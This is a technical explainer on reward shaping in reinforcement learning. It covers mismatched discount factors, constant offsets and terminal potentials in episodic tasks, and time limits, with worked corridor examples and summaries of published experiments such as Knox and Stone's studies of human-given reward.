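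Differences in potential between states can also change the agent's preferences in tasks that never end. For example, suppose a robot is at a bench where it earns 1 per step. It can spend one step, with no reward, moving to a second bench where it earns 0.9 per step forever. The designer correctly considers the first bench better and gives it a potential of 20, and gives the second a potential of 0. The robot's γ is 0.999, but the shaping formula uses 0.99.

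Without shaping, staying is worth 1,000 and moving is worth about 899. Matched shaping would subtract 20 from both. The mismatch subtracts another 9 × 20 = 180 from staying and nothing from moving. Staying is then worth 800 and moving about 879, so the robot leaves the better bench because the designer gave that bench a higher potential.

The residual reinforces the preferences that the designer wrote into the potential when γ' is above γ, and opposes them when γ' is below γ. A rough potential is therefore risky when γ' is too high, because the agent may follow the designer's guesses instead of the task. When γ' is too low, even an accurate potential can steer the agent away from good states.

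### When is a mismatch harmless?

A constant potential does not change the optimal policy in a continuing task. If Φ = k everywhere, the shaping reward is (γ' − 1)k on every step, which is a reward offset. For other potentials, a bound limits how much the agent can lose.

Suppose Φ always lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, including the 0 of any terminal state. The discounted average Φ̄ then lies between m and M for every policy. Two policies with the same start can therefore differ in their total residual by at most

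B = |γ' − γ|/(1 − γ) × (M − m)

Let π be the best policy for the original task and ρ the best policy after mismatched shaping. Any task reward ρ loses relative to π must be offset by a gain in the residual, so the loss is at most B. If π's task reward exceeds every other policy's by more than B, π remains the best policy after shaping.

It's enough to compare policies that always take the same action in the same state, since at least one of them is optimal. If other policies were included, the gap would be tiny in almost any task. In the corridor, for example, waiting once and then advancing reduces the return very little, but a policy that always takes the same action in each position can't do this, because if it waits once, it will wait there forever.

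The bound is close to the actual loss in the first example. The potentials range from 0 to 12 and the factor is 1, so B = 12, while the agent that waits in front of the goal loses 10. In the second example, B = 9 × 48 = 432, which is almost useless as a bound for an episode worth less than 10. B is this large because the formula allows for an agent that spends its whole horizon at the highest potential, whereas the walk to the goal takes five steps.

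A tighter bound holds when the residual is never positive. No other policy can gain from the residual in that case, so the loss is at most the total amount the residual subtracts along the original best path. In the second example, this total is 12.73, which is more than the goal's value of 9.61, so the bound correctly doesn't guarantee that the agent will walk. Before the potential is quadrupled, the total is only 3.18, so the bound guarantees that quitting at the start can't be optimal.

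Both bounds shrink in proportion to the potential. A designer who can't match the discount factors, perhaps because the agent's code doesn't expose its γ, can therefore reduce the possible loss by scaling the potential down, though this also weakens the guidance from shaping.

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes. These are shaping with the task's discount factor, multiplying by a positive constant, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's expected reward. Shaping with a different discount factor therefore preserves the whole ranking only if some combination of these changes could produce the same result.

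*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that if the two discount factors differ, then in nearly every environment there are reward functions that differ only by shaping with the first discount factor but have different optimal policies under the second. The theorem excludes only what *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls trivial environments, where the agent's action never affects which state comes next. The necessity half of the 1999 theorem is weaker in this respect because the environment, as well as the reward, can be chosen to construct the counterexample.

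Mismatched shaping can change which policies are optimal in any environment where actions make a difference. If the task's own reward is 0 everywhere, every policy is optimal, and matched shaping keeps it that way. Mismatched shaping adds a reward proportional to the potential of each state the agent enters. A designer can choose the potential so that some policies collect more of this reward than others, and then not every policy is optimal.

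Matched shaping doesn't change what an optimal agent does, so an observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether its reward includes such shaping. An observer who assumes the wrong γ may therefore infer a reward that includes shaping matched to that γ rather than the agent's. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that the observer then has no general guarantee of recovering the right optimal policies. The result applies to every model of behaviour whose predictions are unchanged by shaping matched to the model's own discount factor, including the usual assumption that the observed agent is optimal.

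### Plain differences in published systems

Few controlled experiments vary γ' while keeping the agent's γ fixed. The clearest practical report is *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), in which Jeon, Heim and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid robot to run. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm, with γ = 0.99. Their potentials measured how upright the robot was, how close its body was to a target height, and how well its leg joints kept to a regular posture.

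The group found that the usual formula could make learning unstable, so they set γ' to 1. They acknowledge that this "technically" sacrifices policy invariance but report that training became much faster and more stable. They give no measurements for this comparison and cite earlier work by Grześ and Kudenko, who studied how the discount factor affects the size and sign of shaping rewards. The paper's main benchmark compares the potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping and with no shaping, so it doesn't isolate the effect of γ' either.

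The bound above suggests why the group could give up the guarantee with so little loss. Their three potentials each have a weight of 1 in the reward and together consist of six terms between 0 and 1, so the combined potential lies between 0 and 6. At γ = 0.99, plain differences leave a residual of at most 0.06 per step, or a discounted total of 6 over an endless run. The rewards for following the commanded speed and turning rate can reach 15 per step, or a discounted total of 1,500 over such a run. If we assume that the published weights are accurate and the terminal potential is 0, the mismatch can reduce the discounted return by at most 6.

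The direction of the residual also helps. The potentials are positive and γ' is above γ, so the mismatch rewards the robot for continuing the episode. The episode ends early if the robot tips over too far, collides with itself, or moves or spins too fast. The designers already penalise those endings, so an extra incentive to avoid them mostly agrees with the task. The positive result is weak evidence about tasks like the corridor, where success ends the episode and the potential can be larger than the goal reward.

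Matched shaping can also give misleading signals from one step to the next, which is a reason to drop γ. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, calculate when an improvement earns a negative reward. If the potential rises from a positive value Φ to Φ + δ, the shaping reward γ(Φ + δ) − Φ is negative whenever

δ < (1 − γ)/γ × Φ

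When the humanoid robot's potential is 5, any improvement smaller than about 0.05 therefore earns a negative shaping reward. The control policy acts 100 times per second, so a steady improvement in posture can easily be too small on each step. Plain differences avoid this because the reward is positive whenever the potential rises and negative whenever it falls. With negative potentials, matched shaping instead rewards small declines.

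Müller and Kudenko propose another remedy that keeps γ' equal to γ. They add a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, which shifts the shaping reward by the same amount for every step between such states. The guarantee still holds as long as terminal states keep a potential of 0. However, the constant also changes the reward for entering a terminal state, and they warn that this can mislead the agent early in training.

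They also say that the potential Φ should stay below the goal reward R when a task gives no reward before the goal and the agent's initial value estimates are all 0. Otherwise, the first visit to the goal gives a negative shaped reward and discourages the agent from returning. This argument is about learning under matched shaping, but Φ < R is also the condition under which plain differences give the agent no reason to wait forever in front of the goal.

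Language models now write shaping rewards too, often without a discount factor. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write reward functions for small grid worlds and simulated robots, then used those rewards to train agents with PPO at γ = 0.99. They say that the generated rewards "do not enforce the discount correction", and they don't claim that the rewards guarantee policy invariance.

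A typical hand-written example in their paper is a bonus of 0.2 for picking up a key. If the state records whether the agent has ever picked up the key, this bonus is the undiscounted difference of a potential that is 0 before the pickup and 0.2 afterwards. Matched shaping would offset the bonus with small penalties on later steps and a final penalty when the episode ends, but the one-time bonus has no such penalties. At γ = 0.99 and with a goal worth 1, the bonus can justify a detour of about 22 steps for a key near the start, even if the agent doesn't need it. If a locked door blocks the way to the goal, the agent has to fetch the key anyway, so the bonus is much less likely to do harm.

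Some of the generated rewards made agents perform worse. On LavaGap, where the agent must cross a gap in a strip of lava, the success rate was 64.4% without shaping and 38.2% with a reward the model wrote in a single attempt. But Wang and colleagues trace most failures to rewards that agents could collect repeatedly and to misunderstandings of the environment's interface. Their experiments don't show how much the missing γ contributed, if at all.

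A plain difference can also be the task reward itself. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026) study agents whose sensors may misreport events such as picking up coffee. The agent tracks the probability that it has completed the task and the probability that it has failed irrecoverably. Its reward on each step is the rise in the first probability minus the rise in the second. This difference defines what the agent should achieve, so leaving out the agent's discount factor of γ = 0.99 isn't a shaping error. When the sensors are perfect, the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure.

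To speed up learning, the same paper adds a separate shaping reward that does use the agent's γ. However, its potential is highest in the state that represents success, instead of 0 there, so matching the discount factors isn't enough to secure the guarantee. In a successful episode of n steps, the shaping reward leaves an extra γⁿΦ(success), which is larger the sooner the agent succeeds. Here the extra reward favors the same behavior as the task, but a designer who checked only that γ' equals γ would not notice it.

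## Why does a constant added to every reward matter when episodes can end?

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy in a continuing task, but in an episodic task the agent's choices affect how many times it receives the constant. How much this matters depends on γ and episode length.

### How much does an offset add?

Suppose a designer adds c to every reward. In a continuing task, the agent receives c on every step for ever, so the return of each policy changes by

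c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1−γ)

This amount is the same for all policies and drops out of any comparison between them.

If an episode ends after T steps, the agent receives c only T times. The easiest way to find the discounted total is to take the endless stream and subtract the part the agent never receives. That part is also an endless stream of c, but it starts T steps late, so it is worth γᵀc/(1−γ) at the start of the episode. The offset therefore adds

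c(1−γᵀ)/(1−γ)

which depends on T. Making an episode one step longer, from T steps to T+1, adds γᵀc. With c = 1, the totals are:

| Length of episode | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 steps | 6.5 | 9.6 | 9.96 | 10 |
| 100 steps | 10.0 | 63.4 | 95.2 | 100 |
| 1,000 steps | 10.0 | 100.0 | 632 | 1,000 |
| Never ends | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | infinite |

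Discounting limits how much episode length matters. At γ = 0.9, the constant adds almost as much to the return of a 100-step episode as it would if the episode never ended, because 100 steps is much longer than the effective horizon of 10 steps. When an episode of T steps is much shorter than the horizon, the constant adds about cT. At γ = 1 it adds exactly cT, so an extra step adds the full c however late it comes.

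In the corridor at γ = 0.9, an offset of 1 adds 4.095 to the return from walking to the goal, 1 to the return from quitting at once and 10 to the return from waiting forever. An offset of −1 subtracts the same amounts. A positive offset therefore favours waiting, and a negative one favours quitting. De Asis and colleagues describe how subtracting a large enough constant makes it best to end the episode as quickly as possible, while adding a large enough one makes it best to keep the episode going.

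If the length of an episode is random, γᵀ in the formula becomes its expected value, so the average length alone determines the offset's effect only when γ = 1. For example, suppose one policy always takes 10 steps, while another takes 1 or 19 with equal probability. Both average 10 steps, so without discounting an offset of 1 adds 10 to each policy's expected return. At γ = 0.9, it adds 6.51 to the first and only 4.82 to the second, because the extra steps in the long episodes come late and are heavily discounted.

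### Episodes of fixed length, and resets that aren't endings

If every episode lasts exactly T steps whatever the agent does, adding a constant c to every reward can't change which policy is best, even at γ = 1. With n steps left, the offset adds the same amount to every policy's return, c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), or cn when γ = 1, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A time limit alone doesn't give episodes a fixed length. If a simulated robot's episodes end after 1,000 steps or when it falls, the robot can still shorten them by falling, so the offset affects how attractive falling is.

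Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, write that a common offset can be used only in continuing tasks because in episodic ones "it changes the underlying problem". An environment can, however, return to its starting position without the task ending. In their continuing versions of several episodic robot simulations, the simulator still puts the robot back at the start when it is about to fall, but the agent receives a penalty of 10 for the reset and the rewards after it count towards the same return.

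A constant offset c matters only if the agent's return excludes the rewards that follow a reset. If the return includes them, the agent receives c at every step, before and after each reset, so the offset adds c/(1−γ) to every policy's return and leaves their ranking unchanged. The robot's body, the physics and the reset conditions can be the same in both cases.

### Why must terminal states have a potential of zero?

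Potential-based shaping can also change the best policy if terminal states have non-zero potentials. The total shaping reward over an episode of N steps is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent's actions can affect the first term, which depends on where and when the episode ends.

Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example. From a state with potential 0, the agent can move to either of two terminal states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. At γ = 0.9, the rewards are:

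| Ending | Task reward | Potential | Shaped reward with these potentials | Shaped reward with terminal potentials of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1,000 | 900 | 0 |
| Second | 100 | 10 | 109 | 100 |

The agent should choose the second ending, but with the potentials as given it chooses the first. This happens whenever 1000γ > 100 + 10γ, that is, for every γ above 10/99 (about 0.101). Setting both terminal potentials to 0 restores the right choice at any discount factor.

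The original theorem seems not to need this rule, since it allows a terminal state to be an absorbing state that loops back to itself. If that state has potential Φ and γ is below 1, each step in the loop gives a shaping reward of (γ − 1)Φ, and the discounted sum of these rewards over infinitely many steps is −Φ. This cancels the Φ that the agent gained on entering. But a training program normally stops at the terminal state, so the agent keeps the gain unless the terminal potential is 0.

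Grześ had earlier suggested setting the shaping reward on the final transition to 0 instead. He later rejected this because it can move the problem back one step. The total discounted shaping reward becomes γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) − Φ(s₀), so the agent can gain by ending its episode from a state with a high potential.

Giving all terminal states the same non-zero potential C is sure to preserve the ranking of policies only in some undiscounted tasks. At γ = 1, each episode that ends gains the same C, so the ranking doesn't change as long as every policy eventually ends the episode. Grześ derives this by writing the undiscounted task as a linear program whose variables are the expected numbers of times the agent takes each action in each state. With discounting, an episode that ends after N steps gains γᴺC, which favors early endings when C is positive. At γ = 0.9 and C = 10, an agent gains 9 if the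 episode ends after one step and 5.9 if it ends after five.

The problem also appears in games with several agents. In one of Grześ's examples, two agents act twice and share the outcome. The first agent's opening move either guarantees a reward of 9 or leads to a second round, in which the agents get 10 if they choose the same action and −10 if they choose differently. If the −10 ending has a large enough potential and the game stops there, reaching it becomes a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. This outcome is not an equilibrium in the original game.

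### What happens at a time limit?

Grześ requires a potential of 0 at the last state of every episode, whether the episode reaches a terminal state or a program cuts it off after a fixed number of steps. A state where one episode is cut off can keep its ordinary potential in other episodes that pass through it.

Müller and Kudenko also require the potential to be zero when an episode is cut off, because no later step subtracts the potential added on the last step.

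Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the purpose of the limit. Many algorithms update their estimate of a state's value towards a target made up of the reward just received and γ times the estimated value of the next state. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is known as bootstrapping. At a true ending, the target is the reward alone, because nothing follows. For time limits, Pardo and colleagues distinguish two cases:

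- **The limit is part of the task.** The agent should do as well as possible within the allotted time, so the cut-off is a real ending and the target is the reward alone. The agent also needs the remaining time as an input, since the same position is worth less when little time is left.
- **The limit exists only for training.** It lets the agent start again from varied positions, but the task itself has no limit. The target should then include the estimated value of the last state, as if the episode had continued.

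In one experiment, agents that handle time limits differently learn different behaviour on a small grid with a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in the opposite corner. Each move costs 1, staying put costs nothing, and each episode lasts at most three steps. An agent that is given the remaining time heads for the nearest goal if it can reach it and otherwise stays where it is. An agent that bootstraps at the cut-off learns to go for the more valuable goal, even when the trip would take more than three steps. A standard agent, which does neither, always heads for the nearest goal, even when there isn't enough time to get there.

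The second method can produce behaviour that lasts much longer than any training episode. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps and report that it learned to hop for at least a million steps. When they treated a time limit as the true end of the episode and showed the robot the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end to gain distance. This makes sense if the run ends there, but the robot would fall if the simulation continued.

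Current software separates the two kinds of ending. In an example from *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard interface for training environments, an agent is driving in a race. If the last lap is a termination, the agent should plan for exactly that number of laps, but if it is a truncation, the agent should drive as if the race will go on. The code library in *rl-triton* (2026) likewise uses a value of zero after termination and a separately supplied value after truncation. It can't read that value from the next entry in its stored data, which belongs to a new episode. Code that computes shaping rewards from stored data could mistakenly use the new episode's starting potential as Φ(s').

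### Combining a zero potential with a continued value estimate

A zero potential at the cut-off and a continued value estimate are each correct under certain conditions, but they don't work together. Let s' be the state at the cut-off, s the state before it, and V the value without shaping. Matched shaping lowers the value of s' to V(s') − Φ(s'). If the program keeps the potential and continues the value estimate, the target is

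r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] = r + γV(s') − Φ(s)

This is the unshaped target minus Φ(s), exactly as the invariance theorem requires. Setting the potential at s' to 0 would remove the first γΦ(s') but leave the −γΦ(s') that comes from the bracket. Nothing would then cancel it, so the target would be too low by γΦ(s'). For positive potentials, the four combinations are:

| | Potential kept at the cut-off | Potential set to 0 |
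|---|---|---|
| Value estimate continues | Correct if the task has no time limit | Too low by γΦ(s') |
| Value estimate stops | Too high by γΦ(s') | Correct if the limit is part of the task |

The error can be large enough to change a decision. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, the positive potentials from the previous section are 10 two steps from the goal and 12 one step from it. If an agent advances from two steps away to one step away just as time runs out, the correct target for a task without a time limit is −1, which is the unshaped value of 9 minus the potential of 10. Setting the potential at the cut-off to 0 lowers the target to −11.8, which makes advancing look worse than quitting, which has a value of −10. In training, the agent would average this target with correct ones from episodes that weren't cut off at that point, so the harm depends on how often cut-offs happen there.

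Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can mislead an agent that can't observe the time remaining, even when the value estimate stops at the time limit. Müller and Kudenko trained agents on a grid with a reward of −1 per step, a limit of 250 steps and γ = 0.95. Their initial value estimates were 0, so they shifted the potential by −20 to add 1 to each ordinary step and cancel the −1. But the shift added 20 to the last step of an episode, whether the agent had reached the goal or run out of time.

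In some runs, the agent got stuck returning to a state where an earlier episode had been cut off. The time limit had caused the reward, but an agent that doesn't observe the remaining time can only associate the reward with the state. Müller and Kudenko report that runs in this setting either learned very quickly or did not learn the task within the training budget, and they suggest longer episodes as a possible remedy.

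### An offset is neutral shaping with the wrong last step

The size of that last payment shows how offsets and potential-based shaping are related. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding c to every reward is equivalent to shaping with the constant potential c/(γ−1), except on steps into terminal states. For γ below 1, this potential can also be written as Φ = −c/(1−γ). On an ordinary step, the shaping reward is

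γΦ − Φ = (γ−1)Φ = c

On the last step, the next state's potential is 0, so the shaping reward is

0 − Φ = c/(1−γ)

A neutral change would therefore pay c on each ordinary step and c/(1−γ) on the last. A plain offset pays only c on the last step, which falls short by

c/(1−γ) − c = γc/(1−γ)

So adding c to every reward ranks policies in the same way as leaving the rewards alone and subtracting γc/(1−γ) whenever an episode ends. For a survival bonus of c = 1, the equivalent penalty for ending is:

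| γ | Neutral payment on the last step | What the offset pays | Equivalent penalty for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1 | 999 |

The penalty equals the discounted sum of the bonuses that the agent gives up by ending the episode. If the episode had continued forever, the agent would have received c on every later step. Discounted to the last step, these bonuses total γc + γ²c + … = γc/(1−γ), which is c(H − 1) for an effective horizon of H = 1/(1−γ) steps. A living penalty, where c is negative, has the opposite effect. At γ = 0.99, a reward of −1 per step is equivalent to a bonus of 99 for ending the episode.

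In the corridor with c = 1 and γ = 0.9, we can therefore subtract 9 from the reward for each ending and ignore the offset. Entering the goal is then worth 1 instead of 10, quitting is worth −9, and waiting forever is still worth 0. From the start, walking to the goal is worth 0.9⁴ × 1 = 0.656, so it is still better than waiting, but by a much smaller margin than before. With the same offset and γ = 0.99, we subtract 99 instead, so entering the goal is worth 10 − 99 = −89 and the agent should wait forever.

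The agent loses the same amount at either ending of the corridor, because the offset is the same whether it succeeds or fails. But discounting makes this penalty smaller the later the episode ends. An ending on step T has a discounted penalty of γᵀc/(1−γ), and subtracting this from the neutral total of c/(1−γ) gives the episode-length formula again.

In a 2022 paper on shifting rewards to encourage or discourage exploration, Sun and colleagues treated a constant shift as equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates. Müller and Kudenko note that this analysis leaves out the zero potential at terminal states, which allows the shift to change the best policy in episodic tasks.

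The equivalent penalty grows without limit as γ approaches 1, and the identity doesn't extend to γ = 1. A constant potential then gives Φ − Φ = 0 on ordinary steps, so it can't produce an offset. The offset adds c for each step, so its total depends on the episode's length, and no single payment at the end is equivalent to it in all episodes.

### Making an offset safe

If an offset is wrong only on the last step, a designer can correct that step. De Asis and colleagues use this idea to extend reward centring to episodic tasks. Reward centring subtracts an estimate b of the average reward from every reward, which removes a large constant from the values the agent has to learn. This offset of −b leaves the best policy unchanged in a continuing task, but can change it in an episodic task.

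They choose the constant potential b/(1−γ), with 0 at terminal states. The shaping reward is then −b on ordinary steps and −b/(1−γ) on the last. An equivalent method is to subtract b on every step, including the last, and give the terminal state a value of −b/(1−γ) instead of 0. The last step's target is then

r − b + γ × [−b/(1−γ)] = r − b/(1−γ)

If a zero-reward loop replaces the terminal state, this value is the total of the −b offsets added on every step of the loop. The episode still stops, but the agent's estimate includes the offsets it would have received if the loop had run for ever.

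The effect is easy to check in the corridor with an offset of +1, which corresponds to b = −1:

| Behaviour from the start, γ = 0.9 | Task reward alone | With a plain offset of 1 | With the corrected last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance to the goal | 6.561 | 10.656 | 16.561 |
| Wait for ever | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The corrected version raises all three returns by exactly 10, so walking keeps its original lead of 6.561 over waiting. The plain offset reduces that lead to 0.656.

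The first form divides by 1−γ, which is impossible at γ = 1, so De Asis and colleagues also derive a form with the potential Φ = b. This form subtracts (1−γ)b from the reward on ordinary steps and b on the last step. For γ below 1, it is the first form with b rescaled, and the two produce the same updates if the learning rate for b is adjusted to match. At γ = 1, it subtracts b only once, at the end of each episode. This can't change the ranking of policies that always finish, but it is no longer an offset on every reward. Without discounting, the choice of form therefore depends on whether the task is episodic or continuing.

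The agent learns b during training, so the potential keeps changing, and the argument for a fixed potential isn't enough to show that learning converges. De Asis and colleagues prove convergence both for γ below 1 and for episodic tasks at γ = 1. Their proof applies to estimating the values of a fixed policy as a weighted sum of features, which is simpler than training a neural network to find the best policy.

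### Paying back a bonus at the end

A correction on the last step can also neutralise bonuses that vary from step to step. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) applies this kind of correction to intrinsic motivation, which gives an agent extra rewards for exploring, such as a bonus for visiting a rarely seen state. These bonuses can depend on the agent's whole history, so a fixed potential on states can't represent them.

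Their method pays the bonus normally until the last step and then takes back the discounted total. If the episode has N steps and the bonus on step n is Fₙ, the final shaping reward is

−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γᴺ⁻²F_{N−2})/γᴺ⁻¹

The penalty on the last step must be divided by γᴺ⁻¹ because the agent discounts rewards on that step by γᴺ⁻¹. Otherwise, the penalty would be too small to cancel the earlier bonuses. The potential is divided by γᴺ instead, because the shaping formula multiplies it by γ.

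The method of Forbes and colleagues treats a constant bonus differently from the corrected offset. When an episode ends, the corrected offset adds the discounted value of the bonuses the agent would have received by continuing forever, so every policy gains c/(1−γ). The method of Forbes and colleagues instead subtracts the bonuses the agent has already received, so every policy that finishes has a net gain of 0, discounted to the start. The deduction grows quickly with the length of the episode. At γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a bonus of 1 on each of 99 steps has about 170 deducted on the hundredth. In an episode of 640 steps, the deduction would be about 61,000.

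Forbes and colleagues prove that deducting the bonuses at the end of the episode leaves the optimal policies unchanged if the bonus on each step doesn't depend on later actions. From the middle of an episode, the only remaining effect is the deduction for bonuses already received, and the agent's later actions can't change its discounted value. However, the episode has to end for the deduction to happen. If the corridor had no time limit, an agent that waited forever would keep its bonuses and gain c/(1−γ) over one that finished.

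They see the delay as an advantage, because the bonus can guide the agent's exploration for longer before the agent learns that it is worth nothing overall. However, a very negative last reward can also teach the agent that states near the end of an episode are bad, even though one of them may be the goal. They therefore propose a normalised version that subtracts the average bonus F̄ on every step except the last. This adds the constant −F̄/(γ−1) to the potential, by the same identity as for an offset of −F̄. After the subtraction, the bonuses and the repayment both average about 0.

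Forbes and colleagues compared the two versions on a task in which an agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. In the two settings with γ = 0.995, agents trained with the normalised version averaged about 52 and 51 steps by the end of training, while agents that kept the plain bonus averaged 61 and 62. Agents trained with the unnormalised version still averaged about 635 steps, even though the normalised and unnormalised versions have the same optimal policies.

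## When does a survival bonus make an agent prolong the episode?

An agent has a reason to prolong an episode when the bonuses it would give up by finishing are worth more than the reward for finishing. In the corridor, suppose that entering the goal gives R and that every step also gives a bonus of c. An agent that starts d steps away and walks straight to the goal has a return of

γᵈ⁻¹R + c(1−γᵈ)/(1−γ)

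An agent that waits for ever has a return of c/(1−γ). Waiting is ahead by γᵈc/(1−γ) − γᵈ⁻¹R, which is positive when

c > R(1−γ)/γ

The threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal. The bonus is equivalent to a penalty of γc/(1−γ) for ending the episode. The agent receives this penalty on the same step as the goal reward, so discounting shrinks both by the same factor, and distance doesn't affect which is larger. For the same reason, the threshold stays the same if some of the agent's moves fail and the walk takes longer.

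| γ | Bonus above which waiting beats finishing, for R = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.101 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 |

Raising γ can therefore switch the best policy from reaching the goal to waiting forever, without any change to the reward function. Suppose the bonus is c = 0.5 and the goal reward is R = 10. At γ = 0.9, walking to the goal from the start of the corridor returns 8.61 and waiting forever returns 5. At γ = 0.99, walking returns 12.06 and waiting returns 50. The best policy changes at γ = R/(R + c), which is about 0.952 here. At γ = 1, any positive bonus makes the return from waiting infinite, so no finite goal reward is large enough to make finishing the better choice.

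As c rises past the threshold, the best policy switches abruptly from finishing as soon as possible to never finishing. One step from the goal, entering gives R + c, while waiting once and then entering gives c + γ(R + c). Waiting once is better exactly when c is above that same threshold, and after the wait the agent faces the same choice again.

If the task itself has a time limit, however, and the agent knows how much time is left, then with a bonus above the threshold its best plan is to wait in front of the goal and enter on the last possible step. It then collects the goal reward as well as a bonus for every step. A designer could detect this delay from the episode lengths but not from the success rate, because every episode still ends in the goal.

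### When people give the rewards

The circling bicycle showed that a bonus can keep an agent from finishing even if it isn't constant. Rewards learned from demonstrations can also make circling worthwhile, and so can rewards that people give directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) studied agents whose only reward came from a person who watched them and pressed one key for 1 and another for −1.

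Knox and Stone used TAMER, a method that learns to predict the trainer's feedback from the state and action. TAMER normally works at γ = 0, so the agent picks the action with the highest predicted reward. They instead used the predictions as an ordinary reward function and asked which discount factor would produce the behaviour the trainer wanted.

They had reason to expect trouble at high discount factors, because people tend to give more approval than disapproval. They checked the records of 46 trainers from earlier experiments, 27 of whom had taught an agent to play Tetris and 19 to drive a car up a hill. Forty-five had given more positive than negative reward in total, and the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more positive reward than negative.

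With so much positive reward, an agent can probably find a loop with positive total reward, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. At γ = 0.99, a circuit that averages 0.5 per step has a discounted return of about 50. (The 2012 paper misprints the sum as 100.) By the threshold above, reaching the goal would have to bring a reward of almost 50 to match this, and one press of the key gives 1.

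Earlier researchers had mostly used low discount factors for human reward, apparently without noticing the pattern. Knox and Stone list values of 0 (for TAMER), 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9. One group had used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead was 200 steps away and had a weight of about 0.13.

### Nineteen trainers and a car on a hill

For their first experiment, Knox and Stone trained new agents on each of the 19 reward models that TAMER had learned from the hill-driving trainers, keeping each model fixed and testing 15 discount factors between 0 and 1. In the task, known as mountain car, the agent must accelerate back and forth between two hills until it can reach the top of one. Training lasted 4,000 episodes, and each episode ended after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

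At γ = 1, the car never reached the top in the last 500 episodes with any of the 19 models. At γ = 0.99, the same was true for 18 of the 19. With every model, the agents collected more predicted reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were learning from the reward. Knox and Stone watched the agents from five of the models at γ = 1, and each went round in circuits.

The agents at γ = 1 also performed well for a while before they collapsed. This period varied in length between models, but the decline was quick once it began. A designer who stopped training early could therefore have concluded that the reward was sound.

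Knox and Stone caution that the 19 people had trained agents that acted at γ = 0, and that people probably adapt to the agent they are training. If an agent responds only to immediate reward, its trainer has good reason to reward each sensible move, and these frequent rewards create positive circuits. A trainer might have behaved differently with an agent that had a longer horizon.

The second experiment addressed this by having people train agents at the discount factor under test. Forty-two participants recruited online taught a simulated robot to cross a grid of 30 cells, where the shortest route to the goal took 19 moves. Each participant worked with a randomly assigned γ of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The robot recalculated its plan about 40 times per move, so it responded almost immediately to new feedback. A session ended when the robot had reached the goal five times or made 300 moves.

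Success again fell as γ rose. Significantly more robots reached the goal all five times at γ = 0 than at γ = 1 (p = 0.0006) or γ = 0.9 (p = 0.03). Results at γ = 0 and γ = 0.7 did not clearly differ, but with only seven to ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

The trainers did adapt, as Knox and Stone had suspected. At γ = 0, all of them gave more positive than negative reward, while at 0.99 and 1 most gave more negative. One participant at γ = 0.9 reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only the punishment key worked. But adapting was often not enough, and the reward models of 35 of the 42 participants still contained at least one positive circuit. At each discount factor, the robots that never reached the goal had received a higher ratio of positive to negative reward than any robot that reached it.

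Human feedback is messier than the constant bonus in the corridor, and these experiments don't isolate a constant part of it. But the results are consistent with the threshold, since generous rewards that are harmless at a low γ give the agent a reason to avoid the goal when γ is high.

### Making the task continue

Lowering γ avoids positive circuits, but an agent at γ = 0 can learn only which move the trainer likes in each position, so the trainer has to supervise every part of the route. A longer study, *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014), tried keeping γ high and removing the ending instead. When the robot reached the goal, it went straight back to the start, and the rewards that followed counted towards the same return, so reaching the goal no longer cut off future reward. In a continuing task with γ below 1, any constant bonus in the trainer's rewards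 also adds the same amount to every policy's return.

They repeated the grid experiment with this change and 107 participants. Robots now did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the group at γ = 0.99 had the highest share of complete successes. The share was lower at γ = 1, as expected in a continuing task without discounting.

The high discount factor also had benefits that did not show in the episodic version. Knox and Stone placed successfully trained robots in ten cells away from the best route. Of the 19 trained at γ = 0.99, 18 found the goal from all ten. When an obstacle blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 found another, compared with 1 of 14 at γ = 0.9 and none at lower values. Apparently, the robots with long horizons had learned something about where the goal was, while many of the others had learned only a sequence of moves.

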